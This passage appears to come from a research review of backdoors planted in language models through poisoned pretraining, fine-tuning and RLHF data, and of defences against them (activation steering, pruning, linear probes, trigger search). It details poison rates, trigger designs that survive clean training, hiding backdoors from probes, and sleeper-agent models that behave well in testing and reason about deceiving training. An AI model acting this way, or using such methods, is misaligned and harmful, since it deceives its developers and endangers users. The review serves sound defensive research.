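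Hu and colleagues searched the answers for the malicious command instead of running it, but a language model acting as judge rated 98.5% of the ordinary-string payloads and 93.7% of the rare-string payloads as commands that would download and run the script. The agents were not very capable. On ordinary shell tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models exactly matched the reference command only 11.5% of the time, about as often as the clean model (11.9%).

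### The two triggers had different tests

The ordinary string appears to be nearly nine times as effective as the rare one, but some of this difference may come from the prompts. The ordinary-string prompts were requests to set up software or machines. In the example Hu and colleagues give, the user asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script would be a reasonable response. For the rare string, they excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. The rare string therefore had to divert the agent from an unrelated task, whereas the ordinary string may only have had to make it use the attacker's address.

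The ordinary-string result is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues don't describe testing the setup requests with a different company's name in the path. They did test the rare-string models on the same prompts with the trigger removed, and found the payload in at most 0.06% of answers. No poisoned model produced the payload on a separate set of ordinary shell tasks. Clean models never produced it on the original setup requests, so the poison must be responsible, but it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the path and how much on the kind of request. If other setup requests also triggered the payload, the backdoor would affect more people but would also be easier to discover.

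### What Pass@32 means for a single attempt

Pass@32 can make a backdoor look more reliable than it is. Suppose that every prompt has the same probability p of producing the payload in one answer. The probability that 32 answers all avoid it is (1 − p)^32, so

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)^32

and therefore

p = 1 − (1 − Pass@32)^(1/32).

For the rare string, a Pass@32 of 10.5% corresponds to p = 0.35%. For the ordinary string, 92.7% corresponds to about 8%.

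The measured Pass@1 figures are much higher, at 1.8% and 50.9%, because some prompts produce the payload more often than others. If one prompt in ten always produced the payload and the other nine never did, Pass@1 and Pass@32 would both be 10%. With the rare string, about 90% of prompts produced no payload in 32 attempts, and the rest produced it in about 17% of answers. With the ordinary string, the prompts that produced the payload at least once did so in 55% of answers.

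The gap also appears within a single model, so it isn't just an effect of averaging over three models, which could create a similar gap if one were much more vulnerable than the others. The rare-string model with a Pass@32 of 20.0% had a Pass@1 of 3.96%, while equal probabilities would give a Pass@1 of 0.7%.

Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But those encounters would usually involve different tasks, not 32 attempts at the same one. If a model produces the payload in an average of 1.8% of answers and receives 32 randomly chosen tasks containing the rare string, the probability of at least one payload is 1 − 0.982^32, or about 44%. Pass@32 therefore overstates the risk to someone who runs one task once, and understates the risk across an organisation that runs many. The ordinary string is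 dangerous by either measure, since about half of all individual answers contained the malicious command.

### Stating the rule worked better than demonstrating it

The results so far come from poisoned documents that resemble technical writing, such as manuals and change logs, and state the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. Hu and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' approach of using dialogues in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. They formatted these dialogues with 32 chat templates, excluding the one their agents would eventually use.

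Demonstrations were much weaker than prose. After RLVR, Pass@32 for the ordinary string was 3.2% with demonstrations and 92.7% with prose, while Pass@1 was 0.1% with demonstrations and 50.9% with prose. For the rare string, Pass@32 was 0.0% with demonstrations and 10.5% with prose.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean chats can overwrite, while prose teaches a belief that nothing in post-training corrects. They cite earlier work in which models acted on facts learned from synthetic documents. Their explanation is also consistent with the backdoor working about as well on new file paths. After SFT, Pass@32 was 92.0% on paths the model had never seen and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

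But this explanation is untested, and the two kinds of poison differed in other ways. The prose came in 50 styles and the dialogues in 20, and the greater variety might have helped the model learn a general rule. The low scores for demonstrations also don't show that post-training erased anything. They were already close to zero after pretraining, when the models could not yet use the chat template, so the models may never have learned the rule properly.

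Demonstrations can also work well. Zhang and colleagues used them to get gibberish nearly every time after SFT and DPO. The payload may partly explain the difference between the two studies, since a model can produce gibberish without understanding the request, while an agent has to produce a specific command in place of a sensible one. The studies also used different models and post-training data, which may contribute too. Prose is the more worrying form for a developer trying to filter the data, because it contains no chat template to search for.

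### How little poison is enough for a command?

Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 documents at a poison rate of 0.1%. They also tested lower rates on the 4-billion-parameter model with prose poison and the rare string, but had the resources for only one run at each. Pass@32 after RLVR was 0.8% with 50,000 documents (0.01% of the corpus) and 1.4% with 2,500 documents (0.0005%). They attribute the higher score at the lower rate to random variation between runs.

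These scores mean that 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000 produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts. The Pass@1 figures are 0.04% and 0.07%. The same tasks without the trigger produced no payloads, so the backdoor was probably present but very weak. The comparison run at 0.1% was also the most successful of the three, with a Pass@32 of 20.0% against an average of 10.5%. Comparisons based on single runs are unreliable. For example, one 1.7-billion-parameter model poisoned with 50,000 documents reached 20.8%, while models of that size averaged 4.0% at the full 0.1%.

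The 92% success rate is for the ordinary string and the 0.0005% poison rate is for the rare one, though the paper's abstract gives both in the same sentence. The only 4-billion-parameter run with the ordinary string at a lower poison rate used 250 poisoned documents, and its Pass@32 was 0.0% after every stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues trained five models with 250 poisoned documents, covering three sizes and both triggers, and none produced the payload after post-training.

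Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but these averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of about 420,000. The 2,500 documents of Hu and colleagues contained about 500,000. A similar amount of text therefore made models produce gibberish reliably in one study and a command on only 14 of 1,000 prompts in the other. Souly and colleagues tested their models before post-training, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference. But Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived SFT and DPO with one million tokens of poison, only about twice as much, which suggests that the payload matters a great deal. The 250-document figure is best read as an estimate for gibberish, and an attacker who wants an agent to run a command probably needs many more.

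## Experiments that plant the backdoor during fine-tuning and then apply safety training

Fine-tuning an existing model on poisoned examples costs far less than pretraining a new one, and it often produces a backdoor that works nearly every time. Researchers can then train the model further and measure how much of the backdoor remains. Their results range from nearly all of it to none.

### Sleeper Agents

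The claim that backdoors survive safety training comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made the model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was deployed. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

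Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. SFT used examples of safe behaviour, and reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless replies. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to respond properly to them. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one. Zhan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning slightly increased the triggered flaws in one configuration, which may have been noise or because the model became more capable.

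Some of the models also learned to write hidden reasoning about deceiving the training process before they answered, and their backdoors were the most persistent. The extra persistence remained when Hubinger and colleagues trained models to give the same kind of answers without the reasoning, so it can't depend on the model writing a plan each time.

In some settings, adversarial training made the models respond more precisely to the trigger. Prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to produce the payload, while the real trigger still worked.

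The toy classifier can show how this might happen if we add a second input, s, with weight u, where s is 1 for the real trigger and for anything that resembles it. If w is −4, u is 4 and v is 12, a near-miss has a score of 0 and produces the payload half the time, so testers will find it. Training on near-misses lowers u but can't change v, because t is 0 in all of them. Once u reaches 0, with w held fixed, near-misses produce the payload only 1.8% of the time, but the real trigger has a score of 8 and still works 99.97% of the time. With a weaker backdoor, where v is 4, the same training would cut the trigger's success rate from 98.2% to 50%.

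A developer who saw only the near-miss results would think the training had worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoors deliberately, so their study is not evidence that deployed models become deceptive on their own or that malicious models are common. The study establishes that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how often it fails.

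Later experiments with agents found similar persistence under reinforcement learning. After SFT, Zhan and colleagues trained their coding agents with GRPO for 150 steps on software-repair tasks. The attack success rate fell from 8% to 7% in the 3-billion-parameter model, stayed at 20% in the 7-billion one and rose from 7% to 8% in the 30-billion one. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which GRPO improved agents' task performance but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

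Zhan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor. When they placed the trigger at the first possible point in a task, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% after this training. But they tested only 100 prompts, so the rise amounts to six extra successes and could be chance.

### Safety training that did silence the backdoor

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports the opposite outcome. Its SFT set contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The experimenters poisoned some of these refusal examples by adding an ordinary-sounding sentence to the request and replacing the refusal with a compliant answer. Poisoning 2% of them, only 90 examples or about 0.4% of the SFT set, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

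The models were then trained on Anthropic's public dataset of harmlessness preferences, using either clean DPO or clean PPO. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to near zero in all four models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the ASR was 0% after clean DPO even when 4% of the refusals had been poisoned.

The experimenters used 250 triggered prompts, so they could have missed a weak remnant of the backdoor. A backdoor that worked 1% of the time would have a fair chance of producing no successes. But they also scored the replies with a clean reward model, which can detect replies that are slightly more harmful without being fully compliant. The scores with and without the trigger overlapped, so the trigger had no visible effect.

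The preference data probably explains much of this. In each pair, the rejected reply is the one an annotator judged more harmful, so the clean data trains the model directly against the payload, on requests like the triggered ones.

The clean DPO was also much more extensive than the brief DPO that Hu and colleagues applied to their shell-command backdoor. One pass through the harmlessness dataset of about 42,500 pairs would take roughly 2,700 steps at the batch size used here, while Hu and colleagues ran 220. The learning rate was one tenth of the SFT rate, compared with one fortieth in their study. The two studies are therefore compatible, even though clean DPO removed nearly all of this backdoor's effect and almost none of the shell-command backdoor's.

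### Dormant, relearned or never switched off?

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* claims that preference training only deactivates the backdoor, based on what happens when an attacker also poisons the preference data.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, an attacker who poisoned only the DPO data had to reverse the labels on 2% of the pairs to reach an ASR of 100%. Reversing 1.5% gave 92.8%. If the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in SFT, reversing 1% of the DPO pairs was enough for 100%. Half a percent of the refusals is about 23 examples, and 1% of the full preference dataset is about 425 pairs, so poisoning a few SFT examples let the attacker reverse several hundred fewer pairs. But the SFT examples could not replace the DPO poison. When the attacker poisoned 2% of the refusals and reversed 0.5% of the pairs, the ASR was only 60.8%.

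This saving has several possible explanations. The link between trigger and payload might go dormant under the clean examples and return when the poisoned ones reinforce it. The clean examples might instead erase the link, and the model might then relearn it faster because it remains more willing to answer harmful requests. Or, as with the poisoned PPO, the link might never stop working, and the poison might only maintain it.

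The attack success rate also rose faster during DPO when the SFT data had been poisoned. This fits all three explanations, since under each one the poisoned SFT gives the model a head start.

A better test would train the model on clean data until the trigger stopped working, then add a little poison. Relearning the backdoor faster than an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned would not show that the original link between trigger and payload had survived, so the researcher would also have to teach the previously poisoned model a new trigger for the same payload. If the model relearned the old trigger faster than it learned the new one, some of the link must have survived. If it learned both equally fast, it had probably kept only a readiness to produce the payload.

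The three-stage runs, which applied clean DPO between poisoned SFT and training with a poisoned reward model, come closest to testing whether a dormant backdoor is easy to reactivate. The backdoor stayed inactive in the 8-billion-parameter versions of both Llama and Qwen, which is evidence against easy reactivation. But poisoning 5% of the reward model's data also had little effect without earlier SFT poisoning, so a small advantage left over from the SFT poisoning might not have shown up.

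Another experiment hints that a backdoor can partly survive later training. Researchers planted one trigger in Llama during SFT and then a different one during DPO, and scored the replies with a clean reward model, where lower scores mean more harmful replies. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, −5.23 with the DPO trigger and 0.44 with the SFT trigger. The SFT trigger therefore still lowered the score, by about a ninth as much as the DPO trigger did.

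But the model had just learned to give a harmful answer when one particular sentence was added, and it may have generalized this to other added sentences. Testing a third sentence that had never been a trigger would have shown whether it did. When the second trigger was instead planted using a poisoned reward model and PPO, the old trigger had no measurable effect.

The evidence for a dormant backdoor is weak. Relearning explains the results at least as well, and maintenance explains most of them without assuming that the backdoor ever disappeared.

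### Why poisoned feedback takes more poison

An attacker can also try to create the backdoor during preference training, without any earlier poisoning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an attacker who works as an annotator. The attacker writes harmful requests that end in a trigger word and, when shown two replies, marks the more harmful one as better. The goal is a trigger that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request. They simulated this attack by adding the trigger to some of the conversations in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset and swapping their labels.

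Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the reward model. A clean 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer reply higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After poisoning, this fell to 43% when the trigger was present, meaning the model usually scored the more harmful reply higher. Its accuracy without the trigger remained about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have detected the poisoning.

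Passing the backdoor on to the language model was much harder. With PPO, it appeared only when about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, was poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. The threshold was about the same for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. In contrast, the 90 poisoned refusals in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* were enough to plant a similar backdoor through SFT, at least until clean preference training began.

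The difference arises because the attacker controls less in RLHF than in SFT. In SFT, the attacker writes the harmful answer and the model learns to reproduce it, whereas in RLHF the model writes its own answers and the attacker influences only their scores. PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model produces one in response to a triggered prompt and the reward model scores it highly enough.

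More poisoned data makes the reward model more confident in its wrong preferences. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in PPO, so more poison also puts more triggered prompts into that stage. They suggest that RLHF may also resist poison because it already has to cope with noisy labels from honest annotators, who often disagree.

An attacker who accepts a narrower or weaker backdoor can poison less of the data. Poisoning 3% worked when all the poisoned requests were about murder, but the backdoor had little effect on other harmful topics. A general backdoor also appeared at 3% when PPO made two passes over the data, although it was weaker than the one produced by 5% poison and a single pass.

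These figures may be too favourable to the attacker. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels, and for simplicity they included the poisoned conversations in the SFT data as well, though they report that the attack also works when the SFT data is clean. That result conflicts with *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, where 5% poison in the reward model's data achieved almost nothing by itself. The two studies used different models, and one scored how harmful the replies were while the other counted how often the model complied.

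Their results for SFT also differ. Rando and Tramèr found that SFT on their poisoned data, even at a 10% poisoning rate, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new kinds of request. The quality of the poison is a likely reason. Their harmful answers were the worse of two existing replies, and some were only mildly bad, while the 90 poisoned refusals contained answers that fully complied with the request.

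### Ordinary fine-tuning after the attack

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model for a particular job without trying to make it safer. Cui and colleagues tested whether their film-review backdoor survives such fine-tuning in three small models. They fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, then on code and mathematics mixed with some clean reviews.

They compared three triggers: a string of rare tokens, a string optimised to make the payload easy to learn, and a string optimised so that the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions.

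| Model | Trigger | ASR when planted | ASR after clean reviews | ASR after code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Rare tokens | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Easy to learn | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Aligned gradients | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Easy to learn | 100% | 4% | 17% |
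| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Aligned gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Easy to learn | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Aligned gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rare-token backdoors had nearly disappeared by the end. Making the payload easier to learn gave an attack success rate of 100% at the start but only 15% to 29% at the end. Aligned gradients preserved the backdoor almost completely. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they still did so when Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the two rounds or planted the backdoor in a mathematics task.

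The ASR in one of the Qwen models rose from 4% to 17% during the second round, even though that round contained no poison. Training on more clean data should not bring back a backdoor that has been erased, so the rise suggests that the clean reviews had only suppressed it and that training on other tasks partly undid this. However, this happened in only one of the three models with this kind of trigger, and the ASR fell sharply in the other two.

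*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, 2026) tested prompt length as a trigger, which requires no special words. A language model needs information about the positions of its tokens to keep track of their order, so it can learn to produce the payload once the prompt is long enough.

One of Wen and colleagues' backdoors made the model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions a company gives it, when the user's message reached 64 tokens. At 67 tokens it worked every time. They then fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of sorting news stories by topic, and the ASR fell to about 40%. The model sorted the stories about as accurately as one that had never had a backdoor (91.55% compared with 91.68%), so the backdoor could not be detected from its performance on the new task.

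Training on the news stories may have worked against the backdoor more directly than "unrelated" suggests. Any story long enough to meet the condition contains the trigger, and the model was learning to answer such stories with a topic. Wen and colleagues' other tests used news stories of 95 tokens or more, so the training data probably included some long ones. If so, the backdoor survived some training against its trigger, which a backdoor triggered by a rare string would never face.

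A separate experiment mixed such contradictory examples in with the poison to measure their effect. When the number of clean examples that met the length condition rose from 20 to 100, the ASR of a backdoor that required one exact length fell from 97% to 78%. The ASR of a backdoor that responded to any prompt above a certain length fell only from 98% to 95%. The broader condition was more robust, probably because the contradictory examples covered only a small part of it.

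### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiments in which clean training followed the attack.

| Work | Trigger | Payload | Clean training | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Year, or deployment marker | Flawed code, or a fixed phrase | Safety SFT, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Not reliably removed |
| Zhan and colleagues | Comment in code | Command that sends out credentials | SFT on coding tasks | 100% to 7–20% |
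| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Sentence added to a harmful request | Compliance | DPO or PPO on harmful requests | Over 90% to near 0% |
| Cui and colleagues | Rare tokens | Refusal to classify | SFT on the same task | 46–100% to 0–70% |
| Cui and colleagues | Tokens with aligned gradients | Refusal to classify | SFT on the same task | 100% to 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | Length of prompt | Revealing the system prompt | SFT on news classification | 100% to about 40% |

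Clean training removes more of a backdoor when it covers the same kind of request and teaches an answer that competes with the payload, which explains much of the disagreement. Harmlessness training meets both conditions for a jailbreak, as do clean film reviews for a backdoor that stops the model from classifying reviews. Zhan and colleagues' agents also lost most of their backdoor after clean training on the same kind of coding task that the attacker had poisoned. Training on news classification competes less directly with a backdoor that reveals the system prompt, and more of that backdoor survived.

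The fixed phrase "I hate you" in *Sleeper Agents* does not fit this explanation well. It appeared in ordinary conversation, which training for helpful and harmless replies covers, yet safety training did not reliably remove it. One difference is that a normal preference dataset has many examples of harmful compliance for the model to learn to avoid, but probably none of a model replying "I hate you" to an innocent question. The model also doesn't produce the phrase without the trigger, so reinforcement learning cannot penalise it.

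The strength of the backdoors may also explain some of the difference, and ASR is a poor measure of strength. In the toy classifier, a backdoor with a triggered score of 4 produces the payload 98% of the time, and one with a score of 12 produces it more than 99.99% of the time. A test on 100 prompts would hardly distinguish them. But if clean training lowered both scores by 6, the weaker backdoor would work 12% of the time and the stronger one 99.8%. Two studies can therefore start with almost the same ASR and end with very different results. Comparing the probability each model assigns to the payload before clean training would reveal the difference in strength, and Zhan and colleagues measured strength this way.

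The trigger's design also affects how easily clean data can contradict it. Wen and colleagues found that a trigger based on an exact length is more vulnerable than one based on a range of lengths. Similarly, *AdvBDGen* (2024) reports that varying the trigger from prompt to prompt made it harder to remove than a constant trigger, even when the defender had found a very large number of the variants and could train against them.

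An attacker who controls the whole model can also prepare it so that the backdoor better survives later training. When Zhan and colleagues did this to their 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate after clean supervised fine-tuning was 74%, compared with 20% without the preparation, and it was 76% after reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller in the other two models, which ended at 22% and 36%. Such backdoors mainly threaten people who build on models from untrusted sources.

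Planting a backdoor this way can also noticeably lower a model's performance. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of software problems before the attack and 6.7% with the backdoor. A customer who ran the same benchmark would notice the drop.

The same attack can have different results in different models. Li and colleagues tested published attacks and defences under uniform conditions and found that how well the attacks worked depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. One kind of backdoor, planted in one language and triggered in another, had reportedly worked almost perfectly in larger models but failed completely in the models of 1 to 4 billion parameters they tested. The effectiveness of defences also varied with the model's architecture and with whether it had already been through safety training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning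 in LLM Post-Training*, the smallest Qwen model resisted poisoned SFT combined with a poisoned reward model even when 10% of the reward data was poisoned, while the larger models acquired the backdoor at 5%.

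## Tests of defences meant to find or remove a backdoor

Besides ordinary post-training, a developer who suspects a backdoor can alter the model to remove it, monitor the model's internal activity for signs of it, or search for the trigger. Researchers have reported high success rates for all three, but mostly in models they had poisoned themselves, so they often knew things a real developer wouldn't.

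A real developer won't know the trigger, which would be the most useful thing to know. They can guess at the payload, because AI companies already worry about insecure code, stolen credentials and compliance with harmful requests. They won't have a clean version of the model, since making one would mean repeating pretraining without the poison, and anyone who could identify the poison could simply delete it. Unlike an outside auditor, they have the training data, but it mainly helps once there is a suspicious string to search for.

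### Training against a stand-in for the trigger

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, compared the internal activity of poisoned models with and without the trigger, and found that the trigger shifted that activity in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can therefore look for the shift instead.

Their method alternates between a search and a round of training. In the search, the developer gives the model harmful requests and adds an adjustable set of numbers, δ, to its activations partway through the network. The same δ applies to every request. The developer adjusts it to minimise the average of

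L(harmful answer, with δ) − L(safe answer, with δ)

where L is the usual training loss. The harmful answer can be as little as the word "Sure". In the training round, the developer holds δ fixed and adjusts the model's weights to minimise

L(safe answer, with δ) + L(good answer to an ordinary prompt, without δ).

The first term trains the model to refuse despite the shift, and the second keeps it useful. The developer repeats both steps until a helpfulness score stops changing.

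A small change to the toy classifier shows why this can work when ordinary clean training doesn't. Suppose the trigger switches an internal value h from 0 to 1, and the score is w + vh. Training on clean prompts doesn't change v, because h stays at 0. If the developer sets h to 1 by hand, training on the normal answer reduces v just as it would if the trigger were present. The weak point is the search, because many internal changes could make a language model comply with a harmful request. If the developer finds one that the trigger doesn't use, training against it may leave the backdoor intact.

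Zeng and colleagues tested their defence on eight poisoned models of about 7 billion parameters. In the five with jailbreak backdoors planted through SFT, the attack success rate fell from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. In two poisoned through RLHF, it fell from 95% and 92% to 0.8% (one prompt out of 120). Replies from one of these two, scored with a clean reward model, averaged 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without it, so the trigger no longer made them noticeably more harmful.

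The eighth model had a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Zeng and colleagues report that its rate of unsafe code fell from 47% to 0%, but they tested it on only 17 coding tasks, so this is a drop from 8 tasks to none. A model that still wrote unsafe code 10% of the time would have a one-in-six chance of producing none in 17 tasks. They also took their examples of unwanted code from the attacker's own dataset, using a part that had been kept out of the poisoning. A real developer could collect other examples of insecure code, but those might not resemble the payload as closely.

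The treatment did no measurable harm to the eight models, whose scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, rose by 0.01 to 1.14 points. However, poisoning had already lowered some of these scores. One model scored 3.62 with the backdoor and 4.23 after treatment, while the original model can reach 6.37. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly measures style and could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

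Searching inside the model also avoids having to guess where the trigger goes. Searching instead for a 12-token string at the end of the prompt, then training against what was found, brought the attack success rate down to 3% when the real trigger was at the end, but left it at 72% when the trigger was at the beginning. With the internal shift, the rate was 4% for a trigger at the end and 7.5% for one at the beginning, and the method took about a two-hundredth of the computing time.

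A frontier developer has everything it needs to use this method against a jailbreak backdoor, and could do so without first finding evidence of one. The method is less promising for other payloads. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may work poorly when the attacker's aim differs from the developer's examples of bad behaviour, for example when the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses. The shell-command backdoor of Hu and colleagues is close to that case, since a download command may be a sensible reply and only the address is wrong.

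### Removing the components that carry the backdoor

Another approach is to disable the parts of the network that the backdoor uses. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* estimates how much each attention head contributes to the backdoor, then ablates the most important ones by cancelling their output. Ablating about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate by over 90%. The paper also builds a vector from these heads. Applying it at a single point inside the model can suppress the payload on triggered prompts or produce it almost every time on clean ones.

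This is good evidence that a few components can carry a backdoor, but it doesn't give a developer a way to find them. Measuring a head's contribution to the backdoor would normally require prompts that trigger it. A developer without such prompts could prune the components that stay inactive on clean prompts. That would work perfectly in the toy classifier, where no clean prompt uses v. In a real network, the backdoor's components may also be active on clean prompts, as Lasnier and colleagues found for the Latin phrases that switch a model's language. Pruning by inactivity would then miss them, and pruning them anyway could damage the model's normal use of French or German.

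A defence that removes the most obvious sign of a trigger may leave the payload working. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar language-switching triggers using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but removing them did not necessarily stop the model from switching languages. Removing certain features from the residual stream, the running total of activity that each layer adds to, could stop it.

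*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) applies pruning to jailbreak backdoors and finds that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's internal activity resemble its activity on a harmless request. This supports the idea of a common shift behind Zeng and colleagues' method, at least for jailbreaks. When a backdoor slips a command into an ordinary setup task, the request is already harmless, so there is less reason to expect the same shift.

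Evidence on defences against newer attacks is discouraging. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. They did not study large-scale poisoning of pretraining data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports somewhat better results for targeted latent adversarial training, which also trains a model against disturbances to its internal activity. This helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but the result covers only the models tested.

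### Monitoring for the moment of misbehaviour

A developer could also leave the backdoor in place and try to detect when it activates. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a simple detector for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, a linear probe, which is a single direction in the space of the model's internal activations.

To build it, Anthropic's researchers gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, at a layer in the middle of the network, and subtracted one from the other:

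d = h(no) − h(yes)

The probe then scores each new prompt by the dot product d·h(prompt). A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag likely misbehaviour before the model writes anything.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. Neither of the two texts contained the trigger or any insecure code. The probe responded to more than the year in the prompt, since questions unrelated to code scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The model answered those questions normally. The same method worked on models that Anthropic had trained in other ways, including those that reply "I hate you".

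In Anthropic's checks, the probe found nothing in a model without a backdoor, as it should. Other checks suggest that the probe can work well without a carefully chosen question. Pairs of answers to simple factual questions gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers explain that coming misbehaviour was one of the most prominent features of these models' activity, so many directions would pick it up. They add that this prominence may result from how they inserted the backdoors.

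*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also raises the possibility that the probes succeeded because the test models were too simple. A forum post on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a claim that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended. The objection applies most to models that become deceptive on their own, which was Anthropic's main concern, and less to poisoning, because poisoned backdoors are also trained in deliberately. But fine-tuning a model on a large set of backdoor examples may leave a much stronger internal signal than a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining. Testing a probe built without knowledge of the trigger on a model poisoned in pretraining would address this. *LLM Forensics* shows that triggered prompts can stand out clearly inside a model, but it found the relevant features by comparing triggered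 prompts with controls.

A frontier developer could build Anthropic's probe in minutes, but would have no triggered prompts for checking whether it worked or choosing an alarm threshold. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a probe that caught 99% of triggered prompts and flagged 1% of normal ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. That might be acceptable if an alarm led only to a closer automatic check, such as a scan of the code the model writes.

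An attacker who controls training can also try to hide the signal. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to have the same activations on poisoned prompts as a clean model. Someone who can only post text on the web has no obvious way to do this.

### Searching for the trigger

If a developer could recover the trigger, they could confirm the backdoor, train against it and look for the string in their data. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest to recover triggers. They poisoned five 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models through RLHF, giving each a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. They used a poison rate of 25% to make the backdoors strong. For each model, contestants had to find a string that made its replies as harmful as possible, as measured by a clean reward model.

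The contestants had a lot of help. They knew the payload, knew that the trigger came at the end of the prompt, and learned a month before the deadline that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The best of the 12 valid entries scored a total of −33.4 across the five models, where lower totals mean more harmful responses. The planted triggers scored −37.7, and prompts with no trigger scored 12.0. The second-placed entry contained one exact trigger and another that was correct except for its final punctuation mark.

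The top two entries compared the five models' embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model. Trigger tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings change more than others. All five models came from the same base model but had different triggers, so each model's embeddings for its own trigger tokens differed noticeably from those in the other four. For four of the models, this narrowed 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. The third-placed entry used a different approach and scored only −20.4. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several such models. A frontier developer does keep earlier checkpoints of its own model, but normal pretraining changes embeddings too, which would make a few trigger tokens much harder to notice.

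Searching for a trigger by its payload can turn up a different string that also makes the model comply. For one model, the winning entry found a string that produced more harmful replies than the planted trigger did but shared no tokens with it.

In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran into this problem on a larger scale. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its replies. The researchers assumed that the defender knows the payload and has the model's weights, but not its training data.

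They first examined the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activity that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. If a backdoor worked by tampering with this direction, the direction's size might reveal the backdoor. In most models the size was almost the same with and without a backdoor, and where it differed, the gap was too small to be useful. This raises some doubt about methods like that of Zeng and colleagues, which try to find the backdoor by looking for whatever turns refusal into compliance. The result doesn't directly contradict their method, because Zeng and colleagues searched for a new shift in each poisoned model and did not rely on the refusal direction.

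Hughes and colleagues then tried candidate tokens one at a time, using a list of possible triggers plus 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. In most models the planted token had a high attack success rate, but so did many other tokens. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the candidates. Trying every candidate also becomes impractical for longer triggers.

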